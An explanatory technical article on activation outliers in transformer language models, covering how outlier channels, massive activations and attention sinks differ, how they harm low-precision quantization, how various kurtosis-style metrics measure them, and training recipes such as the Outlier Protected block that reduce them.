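# Pretraining transformers without activation outliers, and what success shows about whether outliers are needed

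## What activation outliers are and why their status is disputed

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer updates until the network predicts the next token. Most of these numbers are small, but a few, called activation outliers, are very large. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and found a layer where the median size of the numbers was 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. Engineers want to remove outliers because they make it hard to run a model in low-precision arithmetic, which takes less computation. Researchers disagree about whether a transformer can do without them.

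### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Each position in a token's vector is a channel, and the value in one channel at one token is an activation. BERT-base, a small model from 2018, has 768 channels; larger models have thousands. The vector passes through a stack of attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which work on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, known as the residual stream. A large value added by an early block therefore stays until a later block adds its negative.

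Most current models use the pre-norm layout, in which a block F receives a normalized copy of the vector h while the running sum itself stays as it is:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

RMSNorm, the usual normalization layer, divides every channel by the root mean square of the whole vector:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i \cdot \frac{h_i}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}$$

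Here d is the number of channels and g is the gain, a learned multiplier for each channel. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean first and adds a learned offset at the end.

In this formula, an outlier in one channel shrinks the outputs of all the others. With all gains at 1, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1 and comes out unchanged. The vector (1, 1, 1, 100) has a root mean square of about 50 and comes out as roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2), so the first three outputs are about fifty times smaller than in the first case. Much of the dispute is about whether trained networks depend on this effect.

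An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vectors by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. The score between token i and an earlier token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

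The head's output for token i is the average of the values under these weights. Since the weights are all positive and sum to one, a head cannot give zero attention to every token, even when no earlier token is useful.

Pretraining adjusts the parameters of all these parts to lower the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. (Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both.) At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction each parameter should move to reduce the loss. The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. Adam, the standard choice, scales the step for each parameter separately. Some newer optimizers transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, and this difference affects outliers.

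### Three phenomena that often go by one name

An outlier channel is a fixed channel whose values are unusually large for most tokens. Outlier channels are also called outlier features, outlier dimensions or residual sinks. Dettmers (2022), in *LLM.int8() and Emergent Features*, gives −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67 as sample values of one such channel across six tokens, where ordinary activations are mostly below 1 in size. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters processing a text of 2,048 tokens, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, counted about 150,000 outlying values across the network, all in just six channels.

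A massive activation is rarer and far bigger. It occurs in a few channels at a few tokens, usually the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that channels 1806 and 1423 of Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, exceed 1,000 at the first token. Under Sun and colleagues' working definition, a massive activation has a size above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. When they fed a short sentence into LLaMA2-7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 values met this definition. These values appeared at the output of layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

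The same channel can be an outlier in both senses. For example, channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B is extreme at the first token and persistently large at most others. But the two kinds of outlier do not always share channels. Sun and colleagues identified 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention whatever its content, which is different from having a large activation. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They traced the effect to the softmax, because attention weights must sum to one and the first tokens are visible from every later position. When they had LLaMA2-13B process a book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020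 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the position of those tokens mattered much more than their meaning. Kaul (2024) reports in *From Attention to Activation* that the first token's share of attention can reach 65% under standard training. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. With random strings of tokens as input, the figure was still 91%.

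In ordinary models, normalization links massive activations to attention sinks. When a token's vector holds two values in the thousands, RMSNorm keeps those two large and scales the rest close to zero. The token then enters the attention block as almost the same sparse vector in every text, so its key is almost constant and training can align other tokens' queries with it. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B has a smaller norm than the other keys. Its high attention scores come from the small angle between it and the queries.

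Two recent models show that attention sinks, massive activations and outlier channels don't always occur together. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a learned term in its attention that can absorb spare attention weight. Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks on its real tokens and no massive activations, but it still had outlier channels. Qwen3-Next has a learned gate on its attention blocks. Its sinks are weak and its largest activation is only 38.5, yet channel 1572 stays above every other channel from token to token. A claim that a recipe "removes outliers" is therefore incomplete without the kind of outlier it refers to.

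### Why engineers want them gone

Quantization means storing numbers and computing with them in few bits. An 8-bit integer offers 255 usable levels, from −127 to 127. The most common scheme takes the largest absolute value M in a group of numbers, spaces the levels evenly between −M and M, and rounds every number to the nearest level. The levels are M/127 apart, so a larger M makes the rounding coarser for the whole group.

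Dettmers gives an example with nine activations of one token. Eight lie between −0.53 and 0.34, and the ninth is −2.11. Because the largest magnitude is 2.11, the quantization levels are about 0.017 apart, and rounding shifts no value by more than about 0.01. Adding a tenth channel with the value −67 widens the spacing to 0.53. Values as different as 0.08 and −0.23 then both become 0, while −0.28 and −0.38 both become −0.53, and 0.34 becomes 0.53. The outlier is preserved exactly, but most of the differences among the ordinary values are lost, and this kind of loss recurs at layer after layer of a network.

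Giving each token its own M does little against outlier channels, because a channel that is large at nearly every token inflates nearly every token's M. Dettmers and colleagues measured the damage on web text. A model with 13 billion parameters had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 in 8 bits with a single M, and 16.49 in 8 bits with one M per token. With either 8-bit method, it did worse than a model half its size treated the same way. When they computed the few outlier channels in 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% in 8 bits, perplexity returned to 12.45. Engineers can therefore work around outliers in a trained model, but splitting the computation this way slowed down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

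Some activations are too large even for the common 16-bit format float16, which cannot represent numbers much above 65,000. Activations in Google's Gemma-3 models exceed that limit, so Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had to run those models in 32 bits for *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*.

### How the field came across them

Around 2020, many studies found that one could delete large parts of a transformer with little harm. Outliers first drew attention as an exception to this finding. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed that disabling two specific channels, 308 and 381, breaks BERT-base. Setting the LayerNorm gain and offset of both channels to zero throughout the network, 48 parameters in all, raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen channels gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, disabling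 outlier channels raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

*BERT Busters* also compared disabling the two channels before and after fine-tuning, the short further training that normally adapts BERT to a particular task. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the channels after fine-tuning, the score on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, fell by 44.1 points. When they disabled the channels before fine-tuning, it fell by only 1.6 points, because the remaining weights adjusted during fine-tuning and made up for nearly all of the loss.

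Outliers became an urgent problem as models grew. Dettmers and colleagues found that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outlier channels jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. Simple 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. The growth looks smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, so the jump may depend more on how good the models were than on how large they were. Setting the outlier channels to zero, at most seven of them, raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1%. Two years later, the paper on massive activations reported a more precise version of this experiment.

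### Fatal to remove, yet apparently dispensable

Sun and colleagues overwrote the few massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. When they set these values to zero, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. LLaMA2-13B's perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing an equal number of medium-sized activations had no effect. When they instead replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts, LLaMA2-7B scored 5.47 and 68.94%, practically the original figures. The exact values evidently carry almost no information about the text, but the network depends on large, constant values being there. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as a fixed bias, a constant term added to the attention output at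 every token.

The normalization formula helps explain the contrast. In the earlier vector (1, 1, 1, 100), changing the 100 to 98 barely affects the output. Changing it to 0 drops the root mean square from 50 to 0.87, so the three ordinary entries rise from 0.02 to 1.15 after normalization. Later blocks then receive values for those entries almost sixty times larger than in training. A collapse under these conditions shows that the trained network is tuned to the outlier, but not that transformers need outliers in general.

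Zeroing massive activations does not ruin every model. Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on a wide range of models, this time with the special start-of-text token that most models expect. Setting the activations to their averages was harmless in almost every model. Setting them to zero ruined the LLaMA models and Mistral-7B, whose perplexity rose from 4.99 to 26 million, but hardly affected GPT-2, OPT-6.7B or Phi-2. Even within the Gemma-3 family, zeroing raised the 4B model's perplexity from 6.88 to 172 but the larger 12B model's only from 5.49 to 5.52. The researchers looked for a feature that would predict which models are damaged and found only a weak pattern in how abruptly the activations rise and fall across layers. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations to zero, although zeroing had ruined its predecessor.

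All of these tests use a network whose other weights had adapted to the outliers during training. Models trained with smaller outliers, or none, can perform as well as standard ones. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head; massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard version. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, replaced the normalization layers in the blocks with other stabilizers. At 1.2 billion parameters, their model and the standard one both reached a perplexity of 13.9, but theirs had far smaller outliers. The changes to training that Kaul describes cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

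He and colleagues ask whether outliers are an artifact of particular design choices or something that transformer training needs for the best performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, lean toward the view that they are an artifact. They report that suppressing either massive activations or attention sinks separately does not make the language model worse, and they attribute the usual co-occurrence of the two to the pre-norm layout. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers are "not pathological artifacts" but the means by which a network rescales its other activations. They found that clipping the outliers, or removing normalization, made training less stable and the final model worse. The two positions partly overlap. Qiu and colleagues also trained models with much smaller outliers and a slightly lower loss after adding a learned gate to do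 the rescaling, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues accept that massive activations have a function, as a kind of hidden parameter. It is still disputed whether transformers need the function that outliers serve, with outliers being only one way to provide it, or whether a different recipe would remove that need.

Overwriting values in a finished model cannot settle whether transformers need outliers, so researchers change the recipe (the architecture, the optimizer or its settings), train a new model from scratch on the same data, and check both the outliers and the loss. This approach is promising because changing the recipe does affect outliers. In models of about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero, from 0 to 0.5, and the share of heads with an attention sink rose from 15% to 41%. Lower learning rates made sinks appear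 later and less clearly.

Retraining experiments do not always support the view that outliers are an artifact, and their results can be hard to interpret. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) split the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part that alone determines the prediction. If outliers exist only because a single stream has to serve both purposes, the protected part should have had none. It still had them in a model with 290 million parameters and about the same loss as the standard model. The ratio of the largest channel to the median channel fell from 28.3 in the standard model to 7.0, but the remaining outlier was more concentrated on the first token than in the standard model. Vemula treats this as the outlier's return and as evidence that it has a function, although the ratio fell to a quarter of its original value.

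## Measuring outliers and watching them during training

Vemula's protected stream either reduced the outlier or rebuilt it, depending on the measure. Researchers use at least half a dozen measures of outliers, some with the same name, and a training recipe can succeed on one and fail on another.

### What the common measures compute

He and colleagues measure how unevenly the channels share a layer's total activation size. Arrange the activations of one layer in a table with n rows, one for each token, and d columns, one for each channel. For each channel j, compute the root mean square over all tokens:

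$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}^2}$$

Channel kurtosis compares the fourth powers of these numbers with their squares:

$$\text{channel kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\right)^2}$$

If all channels have the same size, the result is 1. If all but one are zero, the result is d, which is 768 for a model as wide as BERT-base. Multiplying every activation by a constant doesn't change the result. He et al. wanted this property because low-precision arithmetic loses accuracy from differences between channels, not from the overall scale.

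Another measure of outliers is the max-to-median ratio. For each token, it is the largest absolute activation divided by the median absolute activation, and it is usually averaged over tokens. Its minimum is 1, and it has no upper limit.

Excess kurtosis is the textbook statistic for heavy tails. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, computed it from the activation values X with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

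$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0. Park and colleagues cite the work of He and colleagues as a precedent, but unlike the formula in that work, excess kurtosis subtracts the mean and does not first combine each channel's values into a single number.

Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, used another version of kurtosis to monitor models training in 8-bit arithmetic. They calculate it across each token's channels, without subtracting the mean, and then average over tokens. The printed formula divides by the variance of the squared activations, which would make the score fall as outliers grow. Their description fits only division by the square of the mean squared activation, as in channel kurtosis.

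Peak magnitude, the largest absolute value in a layer, determines whether a number format overflows, but it is poor for comparing models because one model's residual stream may be larger throughout. Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) did not apply the usual cut-offs for massive activations, because small models show the same pattern at lower values.

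Vemula's measures separate an outlier's size from its position. The fixed-dimension ratio averages each channel's absolute value over all tokens, then divides the largest average by their median. Start-token concentration divides the top channel's magnitude on the first token by its magnitude over all tokens, so a value above 1 means the channel is larger on the first token than elsewhere. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same channel has the largest magnitude.

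### Two different outliers with the same kurtosis

Suppose a layer has 768 channels, the text has 512 tokens, and every activation equals 1 except in one channel. If that channel has the value 44.2 at every token, it is an outlier channel. If it has the value 1,000 at the first token and 1 at all the others, the layer has a massive activation instead. The root mean square of the channel with the massive activation is

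$$\sqrt{\frac{1000^2 + 511}{512}} \approx 44.2$$

This equals the root mean square of the outlier channel, so channel kurtosis is the same in both cases:

$$768 \cdot \frac{44.2^4 + 767}{(44.2^2 + 767)^2} \approx 396$$

The other measures give very different results for the two layers:

| Measure | Outlier channel (44.2 at every token) | Massive activation (1,000 at the first token) |
|---|---|---|
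| Channel kurtosis | 396 | 396 |
| Kurtosis per token, averaged | 396 | 2.5 |
| Excess kurtosis of all values | 763 | about 393,000 |
| Max-to-median ratio, averaged | 44 | 3 |
| Fixed-dimension ratio | 44 | 3 |
| Start-token concentration | 1 | 339 |
| Peak magnitude | 44 | 1,000 |

Averaging over tokens makes this layer look almost free of outliers despite its massive activation, because 511 of the 512 tokens have a max-to-median ratio of exactly 1. Taking the maximum over tokens, which He and colleagues mention as an option, would give 1,000. Excess kurtosis has the opposite bias and is higher when outliers are rarer. In this artificial example, where the ordinary values do not vary, it depends only on the outlier's rarity, not its size.

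This problem occurs in Vemula's models with 290 million parameters. QK-normalization, which rescales queries and keys before the network computes attention scores, lowered the fixed-dimension ratio to 6.8, close to the protected stream's 7.0. But start-token concentration was 0.13 with QK-normalization and 3.36 in the protected stream, compared with 1.01 in the standard model. A value of 1.01 means the standard model's top channel was about as large on the first token as elsewhere, so it was an outlier channel, although Vemula describes it as a massive activation. With a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream, the ratio fell to 6.3, but concentration rose to 4.69 and persistence rose from 0.58 to 0.96.

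### Why figures from different papers do not compare

The kurtosis measures have different baselines. For a layer of independent, normally distributed activations with no outliers, channel kurtosis is about 1, the average kurtosis per token is about 3, and excess kurtosis is about 0. Their upper limits also differ, and channel kurtosis never exceeds the number of channels. Park and colleagues' excess kurtosis values, 1,818.56 for a standard model and 0.04 for theirs, therefore cannot be compared with channel kurtosis values.

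The same formula can give different numbers for the same network. If the text in the example were 2,048 tokens long instead of 512, with the same single value of 1,000, channel kurtosis would be 117 instead of 396. The possible range also depends on width, and averaging over layers can hide one extreme layer among many ordinary ones.

The choice of tensor also matters. He and colleagues measure the residual stream. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measure it too, at the output of each transformer block, along with the queries, keys and values, and the input to the second matrix in each feed-forward block. These tensors can behave quite differently within one model, so a report of "activation kurtosis" is incomplete unless it names the tensor.

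The max-to-median ratio can rise while the massive activation it describes shrinks. In a model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio at layer 5 rose throughout training, to about 400. The massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising because the median shrank faster.

### What a rotation can hide

Channel kurtosis depends on the coordinate axes. A rotation replaces the axes with a new perpendicular set without changing any lengths or angles. One rotation turns the vector (20, 0, 0, 0) into (10, 10, 10, 10). Both vectors have length 20, but the rotation lowers channel kurtosis from 4 to 1.

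Applying the matching reverse rotation to the next weight matrix keeps its output exactly the same. When all gains are equal, RMSNorm also divides both vectors by 10. Any shrinking of other components that the outlier causes in the original network therefore also happens in the rotated one.

Low kurtosis can thus mean that a large component is spread over many channels, not that it is gone. Spreading still helps quantization, because it can cut the largest value by a factor of up to about 28 in a model with 768 channels. Engineers rotate the activations of finished models for this reason. But the network may still depend on the spread-out component, so low kurtosis doesn't show whether transformers need the function that outliers serve. The same doubt applies to recipes that add a kurtosis penalty to the training loss, because spreading the component out satisfies the penalty.

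One useful check is each token's norm, the length of its vector, because rotating the axes does not change it. In the example with the massive activation, the first token's vector has a length of about 1,000 and every other vector has a length of about 28. Norms are also worth recording because, as McClendon and colleagues explain, a gradient passing backward through a normalization layer shrinks in proportion to the root mean square of the token's vector. They removed large channels one at a time from the token that attracted the most attention and measured the gradient there. The product of gradient size and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%, because other large channels also contributed to it. At least this effect of massive activations therefore depends on the length of the whole vector, which can't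 be determined from the size of a single channel.

Comparing token norms within a layer will not expose an outlier channel, which lengthens every token's vector by about the same amount. Singular values can help here. They measure how much of the activation table's total size lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From an identity that He and colleagues derive, one can compute the highest channel kurtosis that any rotation of the channels could produce:

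$$\text{highest channel kurtosis} = d \cdot \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}$$

Here the σ are the singular values. The result is 4 for both (20, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10, 10). Some rotation can always lower channel kurtosis to 1, whatever the activations are. If a new recipe lowers channel kurtosis but leaves this ceiling unchanged, spreading is a likely explanation.

A high ceiling alone is weak evidence of outliers, because it also occurs when all tokens' vectors point in similar directions and no channel stands out. In practice, outlier channels and similar token vectors often occur together. In layer 2 of a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, He and colleagues saw channel kurtosis exceed 1,000 at about the same time as the average correlation between token vectors exceeded 0.8.

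### A monitoring procedure

A training team should measure each layer separately. It should start with the residual stream after each block, because large values persist there, and add any tensors it plans to quantize. The position of the worst layer varies. It was the second layer in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that outliers tend to build up in the deepest layers, particularly the last four.

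Dong and colleagues tracked outliers during training in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. They compared Qwen3-1.7B, which uses ordinary softmax attention, with GLA-1.3B, whose attention has no softmax. GLA had lower kurtosis over whole tensors. But NVFP4 gives each small block of numbers its own scale, so they also measured blocks of 16 by 16 values, and at that level GLA still had sharp spikes. Teams that train in a format with per-block scales should therefore measure outliers per block.

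They also tracked the flush-to-zero ratio, the share of values that rounding turns into exactly zero. It measures the damage more directly than kurtosis does. The largest number in the 4-bit format is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5, so any value below roughly 1/24 of the largest value in its block rounds to zero. If the largest value is 1,000, everything below about 42 becomes zero.

Measurements should be frequent, especially early in training. McClendon and colleagues recorded activations every 50 steps and saved the full model every 500. They used the same 24 validation sequences of 512 tokens each time, so that changes in the measurements came from the model and not the text. In the 4-bit runs, activation kurtosis jumped in short bursts early in training, and between about steps 400 and 5,400 the large values drifted from channel to channel. By step 15,000 they had settled in a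 small, fixed set of channels. Dong and colleagues used this stability to correct the rounding errors in about 9% of the channels. They also kept some sensitive operations in 16 bits, and together these changes cut GLA's loss gap to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

McClendon and colleagues saw channels settle early in a 16-bit setting too. In Pythia-410m, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout training, the three channels that ended up largest were already the largest at around step 4,000 of 143,000. Which channels become largest is largely a matter of chance. Three versions of the model that differed only in their random seed had no top-three channels in common, so a list of outlier channels from one run doesn't predict the outlier channels in another.

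Saving the sizes of all channels, ranked from largest to smallest, is also more useful than saving only the largest. In Pythia-410m, the max-to-median ratio had largely settled by about step 10,000, but the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking kept growing until the channels above it were about 17 times larger than those below it. The maximum and median alone would not have shown this change.

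The measurement text should include whatever start-of-text token the model expects, and the team should report the attention-sink token separately from the other tokens. The team should also check where the sink is rather than assume it is the first token, because McClendon and colleagues found that its position could change with the random seed.

Kurtosis can rise and fall within a run, so its peak matters as well as its final value. If kurtosis peaks high and ends low, the model had outliers during training and may have relied on them. For training in low precision, the peak matters more than the final value, because the arithmetic must handle even the worst step of the run.

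Comparing two recipes at a single step is even riskier when their weight decay differs, because they may be at different stages of the massive activations' rise and fall. When McClendon and colleagues resumed training near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% on the normal schedule. Stronger decay also made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, at a height roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay setting.

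Kurtosis can also give early warning that a run will diverge. In a failed 8-bit run, Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values depart from its usual slow growth after about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm did not spike consistently until 12 billion, and the loss clearly diverged only at around 15 billion. This comparison covers only one failed run and one successful run, so it does not show how often the signal would raise a false alarm. Monitoring should continue until training ends, because another of their designs was stable until the learning rate began to fall, about 42 billion tokens in, and then diverged as large outliers appeared in the later layers.

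### Does kurtosis predict quantization error?

Many papers treat low kurtosis as a sign that a model will quantize well. In He and colleagues' 2024 experiments, models with higher kurtosis generally degraded more under 8-bit quantization, but of the four standard models trained with Adam, the one with the highest kurtosis degraded least. The relationship is also uneven in Park and colleagues' results, where a variant with an excess kurtosis of 361 did far worse at 4 bits than one with 1,575.

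Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues tested the assumption more systematically in *Beyond Outliers* (2025). They trained one architecture, based on the open model OLMo2, at six sizes from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and five optimizers that transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix: Muon, PSGD, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. They trained the largest size only with AdamW, Muon and Shampoo. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer.

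The design removes an obvious confounder, since a better model might simply have more to lose. For each size, Vlassis and colleagues found the lowest validation loss that all the optimizers could reach and compared the models at that loss. They then rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits, with one scale per row and no further correction. Because the models were about equally good beforehand, their accuracy afterwards indicates how much each had lost. The table gives average accuracy after quantization, in percent, on three multiple-choice benchmarks for the four larger sizes:

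| Optimizer | 350M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 49.2 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Muon | 47.4 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| PSGD | 50.1 | 54.0 | 52.1 | – |
| Scion | 49.8 | 52.1 | 53.7 | – |
| Shampoo | 53.9 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| SOAP | 49.1 | 50.9 | 46.2 | – |

Shampoo's models had the best accuracy after quantization at all four sizes, even though they had the highest max-to-median ratios and Muon's had the lowest. Muon's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 21 points below the best unquantized Muon model. Across the 760-million-parameter models, neither kurtosis nor the max-to-median ratio correlated much with accuracy after quantization. (The abstract calls this ratio "max-to-mean", but the main text uses the median.) The ranking depends somewhat on how one measures damage, since at 500 million parameters Shampoo also had the highest test loss.

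To explain the result, Vlassis and colleagues follow the error through the network. Let h be the activations after module ℓ in the original network and h^q the activations at the same point in the quantized one. The relative squared error splits exactly into three terms:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\|h_\ell^q - h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

A is the error from earlier modules, B is the new error from quantizing this module, and C is the interaction between them. An outlier makes rounding coarser in the module where it occurs, so kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio relate mainly to B. But in nearly all of the measurements at 760 million parameters, A made up most of the total error.

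How strongly each module amplifies the error it receives therefore matters more. Vlassis and colleagues call this the gain, which is A divided by the previous module's R. A gain of 1.2 repeated over 20 modules multiplies an early error by 38, while a gain of 1 leaves it unchanged. For a linear layer, the gain depends on how much the layer stretches the error compared with the ordinary signal. Models trained with Muon had the highest gain in their linear layers, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Vlassis and colleagues offer this difference only as a possible explanation for Muon's collapse.

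The total error R at the network's output did correlate strongly with accuracy. But computing R requires quantizing the network first, so it mostly measures damage already done rather than predicting it.

The study shows that a quick outlier score cannot be used to rank optimizers, but it does not rule out every version of kurtosis. Vlassis and colleagues computed their scores token by token at the output of the last block, whereas He and colleagues combined tokens within each channel and averaged over layers. The correlation also comes from a handful of models, and OLMo2's layout differs from the standard pre-norm one. The number of bits may matter too. SOAP produced easily quantized models in the 8-bit experiments of He and colleagues, but it gave the worst 760-million-parameter model at 4 bits in the study by Vlassis and colleagues.

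Kurtosis can also fail to track quantization damage within a single training run. *When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) quantized all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, rounding only the weights to 4 bits in groups of 128. Rounding raised perplexity by 12.7% at step 77,000 and by 517% at the end of training, step 143,000, although the unquantized model had hardly changed. With 8-bit weights, the increase never reached 1%. The excess kurtosis of the weights peaked at 27.9 around step 87,000 and then fell to 3.3, even as the damage from 4-bit rounding grew.

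Armstrong argues that this refutes the idea that accumulating outliers cause the damage. That is a fair reading for weight outliers in this model. It has little bearing on activation outliers, because the activations stayed in full precision, and Armstrong acknowledges that both problems may coexist. It is therefore worth quantizing checkpoints during training and measuring their loss directly, since kurtosis can fall without the model becoming easier to quantize.

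## Removing or rearranging normalization: the Outlier Protected block and its rivals

Normalization is a plausible cause of outliers because it lets a large value in one channel change all the others. Early work on BERT pointed to the learned gain and offset in normalization layers, which themselves take on extreme values during training. If these parameters were the only cause, a normalization layer without them would produce no outliers.

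He and colleagues tested this in six-layer models of about 130 million parameters, trained on program code with AdamW. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm without a gain, which only rescales each token's vector to a fixed length. Outlier channels emerged with all three, and the version without a gain had the highest kurtosis. Outliers also emerged in the older post-norm layout, which normalizes the running sum itself after each block adds to it. The gain is therefore not the sole cause, though Park and colleagues later included a single gain shared by all channels in their recipe.

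The size of the effect is less clear. He et al. report that kurtosis rises by more than four orders of magnitude during training, which is impossible because the measure can only range from 1 to 768 in a model of this width. Their table of repeated runs shows a more plausible peak of about 132 for the standard block with RMSNorm.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ran a similar comparison in 2023 and concluded that normalization did not cause the outliers and that Adam probably did. He et al. agree about Adam but disagree about normalization, because they also trained models without the standard normalization layers.

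### Replacing what normalization does

Transformers usually train slowly or fail when one simply deletes their normalization layers, and a badly trained model with few outliers proves little. He and colleagues therefore identified what normalization contributes to training and supplied each contribution in another way. They call the result the Outlier Protected block:

$$\hat{h} = h + \beta_1\,\text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = \hat{h} + \beta_2\,\text{FeedForward}(\alpha \hat{h})$$

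Both blocks now read the residual stream directly, without RMSNorm. The multipliers β and α are new, and the attention block has changed internally.

The β multipliers replace an indirect effect of the pre-norm layout. In that layout, each block receives a vector of fixed size, so its output stays about the same size while the running sum grows. Each later block therefore changes the sum by a smaller proportion, which keeps deep networks stable at the start of training. Without normalization, a block's output grows with its input.

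Suppose that each block's output is as long as its input and at right angles to it. Adding the two doubles the squared length of the vector. A model with 24 layers has 48 blocks, so its final vector would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as long as its first. If β multiplies each output before the addition, the squared length grows by a factor of only 1 + β² per block. With β = 1/√48, the total growth in squared length is

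$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{48}\right)^{48} \approx 2.7$$

and it stays close to 2.7 for deeper networks if β shrinks as one over the square root of the depth. He and colleagues fixed β at 0.3 in the six-layer models. In larger models they let training adjust it, starting from 0.1 at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.05 at 7 billion. They also multiplied the initial token vectors by 50, so that the average squared value entering the first block was 1.

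The change inside attention prevents a different failure. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling all activations quadruples it. Very large scores make the softmax give nearly all the weight to one token. The entropy of token i's attention weights measures how widely they are spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is zero when one token gets all the attention. A fall toward zero across the network, called entropy collapse, makes training unstable. Pre-norm layers partly prevent this because they fix the size of the vectors used to compute queries and keys. The Outlier Protected block usually relies on QK-normalization instead, so it still contains some normalization. QK-normalization acts only on each head's queries and keys, after the learned matrices have produced them, so a large value in the residual stream can no longer shrink what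 the attention values and the feed-forward block receive.

In models with 320 million parameters, removing entropy control from the full block raised perplexity on a corpus of books from 16.2 to 16.6. Training then worked only with FlashAttention, an implementation that subtracts the largest score before applying the softmax. A lower learning rate made training stable but raised perplexity to 17.4. Capping the scores with a tanh function, which levels off for large inputs, also worked and gave a perplexity of 16.4.

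The multiplier α is optional and depends on the activation function in the feed-forward block. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, doubling the input doubles the output, so the input's scale matters little. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, is almost linear for very small inputs, so the multiplier brings its inputs to around size 1, which GELU needs to work as intended.

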